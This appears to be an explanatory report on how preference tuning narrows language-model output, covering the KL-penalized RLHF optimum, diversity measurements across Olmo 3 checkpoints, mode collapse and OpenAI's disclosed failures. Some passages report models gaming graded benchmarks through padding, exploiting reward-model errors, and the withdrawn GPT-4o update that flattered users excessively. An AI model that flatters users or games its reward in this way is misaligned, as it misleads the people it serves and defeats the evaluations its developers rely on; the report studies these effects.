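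Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that their experience of entering those models led to the study.

### Models as graders

Human votes are slow to collect, so many tests use a language model to compare or score the answers. Such graders can exaggerate human biases, as the earlier results on flattery and length showed.

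In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. These judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Short replies that leave something to the reader may therefore also be rated poorly, though the experiment tested flawed answers, not deliberately allusive ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model grader may also mark a confident wrong answer as correct, which rewards guessing even more.

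These biases were easy to exploit. Lambert recounts that in April 2024, "Direct Nash Optimization" reported that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with its method had beaten GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers. The result didn't hold up in real use. AlpacaEval and WildBench added length corrections to counter this sort of gaming. AlpacaEval's correction estimates how often a model would have won if its answers had been as long as its opponent's.

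A correction removes the advantage of padding but adjusts only for the features its designers chose to measure. It can also unfairly penalize answers whose extra length is useful. Lambert cites Starling Beta, a model that rose ten places on the Arena after preference tuning. Its answers were longer, and he thinks they helped raters.

### From a score to a model's habits

A test score affects a model only through what developers do with it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the 2025 paper, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but set the wrong incentives.

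Developers can train a model on the benchmark itself or on very similar data. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of similar data by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a model-graded test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Both companies could have trained on it, but the estimate doesn't show that they did.

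Developers can also train for the skill that a benchmark measures, without using its questions. Tülu 3's RLVR stage used maths problems and instructions that a program could check, and several prominent benchmarks test those skills. This is a legitimate way to improve a model, but the *AbstentionBench* results suggest that it can teach the model to always produce an answer. Other skills may also get less attention, which is how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained GPT-5.2's weaker prose.

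Developers can use scores to choose between finished versions of a model, so a test can influence the model's style even if nobody trained on it. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise scores throughout a model's development, including when they select data and algorithms. Commercial developers publish little about particular choices, but OpenAI explained one that went wrong. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with users excessively, then withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the benchmark results looked good and users in a trial preferred the new version, but expert testers warned that it "felt off". The training reward also included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so both training and selection contributed to the failure.

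The Allen Institute made the opposite choice with Olmo 3. According to Lambert, it had checkpoints that scored higher on model-graded chat tests but released one that was better at maths, code and reasoning.

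## How training turns a slight preference into a near-fixed choice

Suppose 55% of raters prefer one way of ending a letter and 45% prefer another. A model that matched their preferences would use the first ending 55% of the time. Preference tuning instead aims for a high average score, which keeps rising as the model uses the first ending more often. Only the KL penalty on drift from the starting model limits this shift, so how far it goes depends on the size of the penalty.

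### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here y is an answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it, and E is the average over answers generated by π. π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT checkpoint. KL(π, π_ref) is the average, over the same answers, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π puts more probability on answers that the starting model rarely generates.

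β is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Some papers use β for the inverse of this weight. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and in Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, a larger β means a weaker penalty and more influence from the reward.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives two reasons developers use the penalty. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more reliable, and it limits how far the model can exploit the reward model's errors.

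The best possible model has an exact formula:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Z(x) is the sum of those products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the formula by substituting it into the objective, which becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every π, and a KL term is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π\*. DPO has the same optimum.

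For any two answers A and B, Z(x) cancels:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

So the final odds are the starting odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in reward.

### From 55:45 to 88:12

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55:45 split among raters in favor of the first letter ending corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the two endings start out equally likely, the optimal model's odds of using the first are exp(gap/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the model uses the first ending about 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, the odds are about 55 to 1, or about 98%.

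It stops at 88% because going further would add more penalty than reward. Moving from 50% to 88% raises the average reward by 0.076 and the penalty by 0.033. Moving on to 100% would raise the reward by another 0.024, but the penalty by another 0.037.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the result in terms of votes. If a share p of raters prefers an answer to its one rival, the optimal probability of that answer is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). A β of 0.1 raises the raters' split to the tenth power, and a β of 0.01 raises it to the hundredth. They report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. For two answers that start equally likely, the formula gives these shares for the more popular one:

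| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues apply this to synonyms. Raters who don't much care which of two words appears in a sentence will split almost evenly, but the researchers expect the optimal model to choose one word nearly all the time. At the bottom of their range, this holds even for a 51:49 split, but at the top the same split gives only 60:40.

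The effect is stronger with more than two options. In one of their examples, a survey asks how best to reduce income inequality, and four policies are the favourites of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. If all four answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, the extended version of the formula gives the leading policy a probability of more than 99.99%. The majority is no larger than in the letter example, but each rival is much further behind.

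A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table assumes Bradley-Terry scores, but a reward model fitted to ratings from 1 to 5 has different units, so β = 0.1 could be a strong penalty in one project and a weak one in another.

### A penalty on drift is not a reward for variety

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that with common settings the objective usually has no varied solution, meaning one that gives every high-reward answer a high probability. This holds even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimisation. On this account, a model can concentrate on one answer because it has been optimised correctly. In their example, two answers start equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a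 value they describe as common, the better answer ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty prevents collapse because any answer that starts with some probability keeps some. Such an answer does keep some probability, but that is a much weaker guarantee than preventing collapse. With a 55:45 split and β at 0.01, the less popular letter ending appears in about one in 500 million letters.

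When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so they keep their starting ratio whatever the value of β. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. Suppose a model initially solves a problem by one valid method 60% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 30%. With a weak penalty, the wrong answers almost vanish and the two methods rise to about 86% and 14%. The ratio is still six to one, and an even weaker penalty wouldn't change it.

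GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They tried several penalty weights and random starts. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula can't fully explain this result, because equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio. A run that settled on 2 had therefore moved away from the optimum. Training can evidently narrow a model more than the objective requires.

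Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the KL penalty has two parts. One favours spreading probability over many answers, and the other favours answers that were likely under the starting model. Because β multiplies both, a developer who weakens the pull towards the starting model also weakens the only part that favours variety. Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two parts separately, and GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards.

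Removing the penalty would make things worse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that without it, a 51:49 preference leads to an optimal model that always gives the majority's answer. But the penalty also preserves the starting model's biases, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With β at 1, the optimal model matches the raters' split only if the starting model had no preference. If the starting model favored one answer 90:10 and the raters are evenly divided, the optimal model stays at 90:10.

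Such lopsided starts may be common. Xiao and colleagues drew two random answers per prompt from the starting versions of two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one answer was often vastly more probable than the other. The reward models' preferences between the same answers were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more word probabilities and so tends to be lower. Some of the imbalance may therefore say little about which kind of answer the model prefers.

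Raters' taste for familiar text, if it is real, would add to the starting bias. *Verbalized Sampling* models that taste as an extra reward of α · log π_ref(y | x). In the formula, this reward raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β were both 0.1, a phrase that started out twice as likely as an equally good rival would end up four times as likely. If β were 0.01 instead, it would end up about 2,000 times as likely.

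### A message with two readings

The same arithmetic applies to ambiguity, though what follows is an inference from the formula and not the result of an experiment. Imagine a farewell card for a difficult colleague. One draft is a plain good-luck message. The other can be read as warm praise or as relief, and the writer intends both readings. Suppose 45% of raters prefer the second draft, a purely illustrative figure. The optimal model's use of the double-edged draft would depend on how often the starting model chose it:

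| Share before tuning | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 29% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Nearly half the raters preferred the ambiguous draft, but few users would see it. The last row matters for working out causes because a tuned model that almost never writes such messages may have started from a model that seldom wrote them, leaving preference tuning little to remove. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* similarly argues that agreement with users shifts only slightly wherever the starting model was already nearly certain.

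The formula would amplify a preference for double meanings in the same way. If 55% of raters preferred the double-edged card, a model that started out equally likely to write either card would end up writing that one 88% of the time. Raters would presumably also prefer a draft with a hidden joke if the prompt asked for one. The inference is therefore most worrying for requests that don't mention ambiguity but would benefit from it, such as a request for a tactful reply to an awkward invitation.

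A comparison of two drafts also leaves out differences in quality among ambiguous messages. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that training shifts each group's share of answers according to the group's average of exp(r/β), which a few very high scores can dominate. In an invented example, every plain card scores 0, while 95% of ambiguous cards score −0.2 and 5% score 1. The average ambiguous card is then worse than a plain one, and with β at 1 the ambiguous share falls from 50% to 48%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99.9%, almost all of it from the top-scoring 5%. Strong optimisation could thus produce a model that almost always writes ambiguous cards, but only a few kinds of them.

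That outcome depends on the reward model scoring excellent double meanings above weak ones. If it gives every card with a double meaning the same slightly low score, training removes the good ones along with the bad.

### Noisy scores and unfinished training

Reward models reproduce raters' preferences less exactly than in the examples. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Developers commonly reduce such judgements to a majority vote before fitting the reward model, so a split opinion can enter training as a unanimous one.

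The team trained reward models both on majority votes and on all the individual judgements. Both kinds favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. When most annotators called a pair a tie, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes still gave its preferred answer an average 66% chance of winning. With a 66% preference, β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the optimal model would choose the preferred answer 99.9% of the time. Some fixed habits could therefore come from a reward model's arbitrary choice between answers that people liked equally.

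Exaggerating the majority's preference can also be useful. If two in five raters pick the worse answer by mistake, a model that almost always gives the better one has corrected their errors. Raters disagree 37% of the time in the Anthropic dataset used by Slocum and colleagues, who note that much of this may be random noise. However, *Diverging Preferences* analyzed a sample of disagreements by hand and traced most of them to individual taste or unclear requests. Length was a factor in 38% to 44% of the cases, and aesthetic taste in 14% to 22%. Treating disagreement as error is reasonable when raters are judging the answer to a sum, but it discards legitimate preferences when they are judging the wording of a farewell card.

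Training also stops short of the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that developers rely on answers the model samples rather than computing the optimum from every possible answer. An ending the model never writes gets no score, so training can miss good but rare answers. Stopping early leaves the model closer to where it began, and Xiao and colleagues expect this to reduce the bias without removing it, because training still moves toward the same target. The 88% figure is therefore the target for those settings, and a real model may fall short of it or, as in the experiment with 1 and 2, go past it.

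Some projects drop the penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports training the small model Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems without it. With a standard algorithm, average accuracy rose from 41% to 54%, and leaving out the penalty made relatively little difference to performance. The comparison covered accuracy and length but not variety. In theory, such training would leave only the highest-scoring answers if it ran to the end, but in practice the number and size of the training steps limit how far the model drifts.

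Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, has no penalty term, and the size of the preference doesn't affect which answer is kept. If two letter endings are equally likely and the reward model scores the first slightly higher, the second is kept only when all N drafts use it. That happens about 6% of the time with four drafts and about once in 65,000 letters with sixteen. These rates are the same whether 51% of raters preferred the first ending or 99% did.

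## Which stage of training narrows the output

In theory, preference tuning should narrow a model's answers, but measuring how much each training stage contributes requires comparing checkpoints. The belief that RLHF is responsible predates most such comparisons and spread partly because people were mistaken about how OpenAI had trained one model.

### A mistaken case against RLHF

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer and that people must decide for themselves. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, slightly favouring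 42. Janus called this mode collapse, another name for diversity collapse.

A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random, but raising it to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. When janus altered the answer about bugs partway through and let the model continue, the model usually returned to nearly the same last sentence.

The post originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. janus later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post from the same company, Conjecture, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The training method was therefore SFT, though human taste still shaped the model because the examples it learned to imitate were chosen by rating.

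The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause of narrower output. janus pointed to an OpenAI summariser that researchers had trained too hard against a reward model, until it wrote every summary to the same template and repeated the same spelling mistakes.

The Conjecture post then compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. The fixation on 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts. Another of janus's examples, a comic story that kept ending early because the narrator walked out, also appeared in davinci, where someone left in six of the first ten attempts, though at a low temperature.

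This was a small test, and next-token entropy can miss the sameness that readers notice. In the discussion under the post, one reader recalled a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such stories could vary at every word before the ending, so their entropy might look normal. The same reader found it far harder to get text-davinci-003 to write different kinds of poetry than text-davinci-002.

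*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured diversity separately in the choice of the next token and in whole answers. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently, so researchers studying the same model could blame different stages depending on which kind of diversity they measured.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with SFT directly. RLHF made summaries less varied than SFT did, both among the answers to one prompt and across prompts. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following. RLHF can therefore narrow a model's output more than SFT does, but the effect depends on the task.

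### Measuring how alike sixteen answers are

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a much fuller comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times, and most tasks had 500 prompts.

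Their main measure is semantic distance. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings e₁ to e₁₆,

semantic distance = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs

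Sixteen identical answers score 0, and sixteen unrelated ones score about 1.

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. It arranges them in a 16-by-16 table, divides every entry by 16, and computes the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how many independent directions the answers occupy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Suppose eight of the sixteen answers recommend resigning, in identical words, and the other eight recommend staying, also in identical words. If the two recommendations had embeddings at right angles, two eigenvalues would be 0.5 and the rest 0, giving a Vendi score of 2. Of the 120 pairs of answers, 64 pair a "resign" with a "stay", so the semantic distance would be 64/120, or 0.53. Both measures use the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

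### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has three branches. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is a group of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues removed Think's written reasoning before measuring, so the figures describe only final answers. These are the average changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's semantic distance:

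| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT appears to cause most of the narrowing in both tuned branches, but the Instruct row is easy to misread because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Instruct's variety went from 100% in the base model to 38% after the first round of SFT, 62% after the second, 39% after DPO and 34% at the end. The second round of SFT therefore made the model more varied, and DPO then removed more than a third of the variety it had.

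Individual tasks show the same path, with large differences in size. These are semantic distances:

| Task | Base | After Think's SFT | After Instruct's SFT | After Instruct's DPO | Final Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
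| Questions about contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |

On TruthfulQA, the second round of SFT restored variety almost to the base model's level, and DPO then halved it. On PRISM, most of the variety was lost before preference tuning began. DPO made the maths answers more varied, and the final reinforcement learning stage narrowed them again.

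Think's SFT data contained about 2.3 million examples, all written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's contained about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that narrow data causes a sharp drop in variety at SFT, and they advise developers who value variety to use more teachers. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in content and format, and the models had different starting points. A controlled test would start from one model and change only the number of teachers.

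The loss at a given stage also depends on how much variety earlier stages have left. DPO reduced variety by only 4 points in Think, which had little to begin with, and by 23 in Instruct, which had more. No checkpoint went straight from the base model to DPO, so the experiment can't show how much variety preference tuning would remove if it came first.

Even when a model's output narrows during SFT, human preferences may be part of the cause. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so a model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers may pick up habits that came from raters' choices. The same may be true of text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned on highly rated samples. Comparing stages shows when a model narrowed, but a preference introduced during one model's RLHF can reach another model through SFT.

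Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes Think's answers alike. When they suppressed the reasoning, variety barely changed on most tasks, and they conclude that the narrowness lies in the trained weights. Their results for summaries of Reddit posts fit that conclusion less well. Without the reasoning, Think's semantic distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The quality of the summaries also fell sharply, so some of the extra variety may just be bad summaries.

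### Different words for the same thing

Average semantic distance across the tasks fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, which means that sixteen answers had the variety of fewer than two completely different ones. But vocabulary diversity, measured by counting distinct words and short phrases and adjusting for length, mostly stayed level or rose. On PRISM, Instruct's vocabulary score rose from 0.24 to 0.70 while its semantic distance fell from 0.408 to 0.090. One-sentence news summaries were an exception, as both vocabulary diversity and semantic distance fell.

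A user who asked such a model sixteen times whether to lend money to a friend might get sixteen differently worded answers that all advise agreeing on clear terms in writing. Counting repeated phrases would miss that the advice is the same. The rise in vocabulary may also partly reflect a fault in the base model, since base models tend to get stuck repeating a few sentences, which lowers their vocabulary score.

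A third measure used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers agreed or contradicted each other. On PRISM, Think's answers contradicted each other more often than they agreed, even though their embeddings had moved close together. Instruct's answers no longer contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The team couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected several legitimate views or just inconsistency.

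None of these measures tests style directly. A model could put the same advice into a limerick, a legal memo and a text message, and the semantic distance between them might stay low. The measures also don't detect ambiguity within a single answer. The experiment shows a large loss of variety in content, which is one part of the hypothesis about preference tuning.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

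Some loss of variety is welcome because it comes from making fewer mistakes. The Olmo 3 base model solves 56% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, and its wrong answers can differ in many ways. A model that learns to solve nearly all the problems will give more similar answers, even if it knows just as many good methods.

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues tested whether training reduced variety by removing errors or by making the correct answers more alike. They measured the semantic distance among all sixteen answers and then among only the correct ones. If the fall in variety disappears in the second measurement, it came from removing errors.

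| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The IFEval result is the most relevant to writing. IFEval prompts set requirements that a program can check, such as a format, and many different texts can meet them. The trained models met the requirements more often, but their responses covered a smaller range of the texts that would have met them.

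Essays, jokes and condolence notes have no answer key, so nobody can divide their lost variety in this way. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, greatly preferred the final models' answers to the base model's on open-ended tasks. Some of the variety lost on these tasks was probably incoherent text. But model judges have stylistic biases, and a high win rate doesn't show that all the discarded answers were bad.

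### Colours, finches and politicians

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to isolate the effect of preference tuning by comparing five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. They wanted to know whether a model could stand in for a population of people with different ideas, which takes more than random variation. Two people have different ideas if one always associates "fame" with gold and the other always associates it with red, but not if both pick gold or red at random.

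In one task, the models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. The researchers created 150 simulated people, for example by assigning each a hometown, an age and a job, and asked each one twice. They measured how much the variation between people differed from the variation within one person's answers. Real participants scored 15.82 on this measure, and every model scored far lower. Preference tuning reduced the score by an estimated 0.495. If that estimate is in the same units, the reduction is about 3% of the human score, and much of the gap between models and people existed without preference tuning.

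In the other task, people and language models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that the population held more than one concept of a word. Human answers gave a probability of 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference tuning lowered the language models' figure by about 0.08. Unlike people, the language models mostly showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may take particular care over political topics during tuning.

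These results are evidence that preference tuning narrows a model, but not every pair was a clean before-and-after comparison. Zephyr-Mistral and Mistral-Instruct, for example, share a base model but had different fine-tuning, so some of their difference may come from SFT. Four of the five tuned models learned from other models' preferences. The fifth, Llama-Chat, learned from human preferences through RLHF, but the researchers excluded its partner, the base Llama model, because it gave too many invalid answers. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of human preferences in particular.

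### Reinforcement learning without raters

A model can settle into one way of writing even when no rater or reward model judges the style. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the pretraining data. The data included three collections of solved maths problems, each in a recognisable format: short Python programs (TinyGSM), code in another format, and ordinary prose. The researchers then applied RLVR directly to the base models, rewarding only correct final answers.

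A model with 150 million parameters started with three answer formats, but before it had gone through the training questions once, nearly all its answers were in the TinyGSM format. It became much more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but by the end of training it was slightly less likely to find a correct answer in 64 tries, because its attempts had become too similar. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose solutions and stopped this decline, while first-try accuracy stayed about the same.

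The most common format at the start didn't always win, and neither did the most accurate:

- One model began with 62% of its answers in the second code format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and it converged on TinyGSM.
- The researchers doubled the amount of the second code format in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mix and with more accurate TinyGSM answers, yet it converged on the other format and ended up less accurate.
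- A model with a billion parameters, trained on all three collections, moved towards prose, which had been its rarest format.

Reinforcement learning also narrowed details that couldn't affect the score. Zhao and colleagues pretrained another model only on TinyGSM, where programs open with a comment restating the question. During reinforcement learning, the model went from using several kinds of quotation marks around that comment to using one. The reward depended only on the final number, so the change didn't come from anyone's preference about quotation marks.

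This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that Olmo's RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, because the two experiments measured different things. Zhao and colleagues tracked the format of maths solutions in very small models, while the 93% is an average of semantic distance over fifteen tasks. Some of the losses within that average were large. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only about half of the base model's semantic distance. The type of reward also mattered. A model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% on average across all tasks, and one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

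RL-Zero's variety also came with weaker performance. Its models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and the model judge rated their stories no better than the base model's.

### Models that vary too much

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows whether training reduced variety, but the base model may not have had the right amount. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people instead. Its measure, the collision ratio, is the probability that two of a model's answers match, divided by the probability that two people's answers match.

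Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of people choose the three answers to a survey question. Two people picked at random give the same answer with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. If a model chooses the answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, two of its replies agree with probability 0.665. The collision ratio is 0.665/0.38, or 1.75, so the model is too uniform. A ratio below 1 would mean that it varies more than people do.

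The researchers tested four small chat models on three large opinion surveys. Three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. For coding problems, they compared the structure of the models' programs with that of human solutions. Both Gemma models were more repetitive than the programmers, but both Qwen models were more varied, and the lowest typical ratio was 0.74. The same model can be too uniform in one kind of task and too varied in another.

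SFT on human answers corrected errors in both directions. After about 3,000 examples, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make the errors worse. For the model that had started closest to 1, the ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

This changes how to read the large losses that Karouzos and colleagues found during SFT. A model that imitates thousands of different people can become more varied, so much depends on whose answers it imitates and how many there are. However, all four models in this experiment had already been through instruction tuning, so it can't show which earlier stage had made them too uniform or too varied. The experiment also used multiple-choice opinions and code, whose answers are much easier to compare than letters or jokes.

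### Headers, bullet points and "delve into"

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, measured style more directly and concluded that RLHF does not make the collapse worse. The study took 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models and counted 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "in conclusion". It then divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large collection of human text. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as people do.

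The claim about RLHF comes from four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models:

| Pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no real effect. All four p-values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Mahapatra takes this as evidence that tuning doesn't increase the distortion. But three of the four ratios more than doubled, and the average change was +373%. The test couldn't rule out chance even for a thirteenfold increase, so it is too weak to establish that tuning had no effect.

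The averages are unstable because a few features dominate them. Tuned OLMo used headers about 2,100 times as often as the human text, and that one feature accounts for roughly five-sixths of its average. Headers are extremely rare in OLMo's baseline text, so even modest use produces a huge ratio.

The pairs also don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because each compares a base model with the finished one and so combines SFT with everything after it. According to Mahapatra, only the two Llama models had been through RLHF, and one of those rose while the other fell slightly. The Mistral pair also mixes versions, with a base model from release 0.3 and a tuned model from 0.2. Adding the checkpoint after SFT to each pair would make it possible to test the effect of RLHF separately.

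The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no tuning as an assistant, used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human text. Mahapatra attributes such figures partly to the prompts. All fifteen asked for expository writing on subjects such as remote work or renewable energy, while the human text covered every kind of document. Recent pretraining data may also include essays that earlier chat models wrote. Either way, some of what readers recognise as a chatbot's style was already present in a base model.

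## Shared phrasing and stray habits in released models

Companies seldom publish intermediate checkpoints of their commercial models, so outsiders can't trace a habit of ChatGPT to one training stage as they can with Olmo 3. They have to test the finished product or rely on what developers disclose when something goes wrong. OpenAI has explained three such problems, some more precisely than others. It traced frequent mentions of goblins to a particular reward, GPT-4o's flattery to a combination of changes, and GPT-5.2's clumsy prose to the company's priorities. Two large academic studies found that different models give similar answers and that editing by models makes people's writing more uniform, but neither established a cause in training.

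### A reward for nerdiness

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. ChatGPT used the words in metaphors, and at first nobody was very worried. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for a cause.

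At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, Nerdy, had a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a conversation) that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which made these mentions about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. The request for playfulness could explain part of that gap, but goblin mentions had also become more common from one model to the next, so the team suspected training.

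OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

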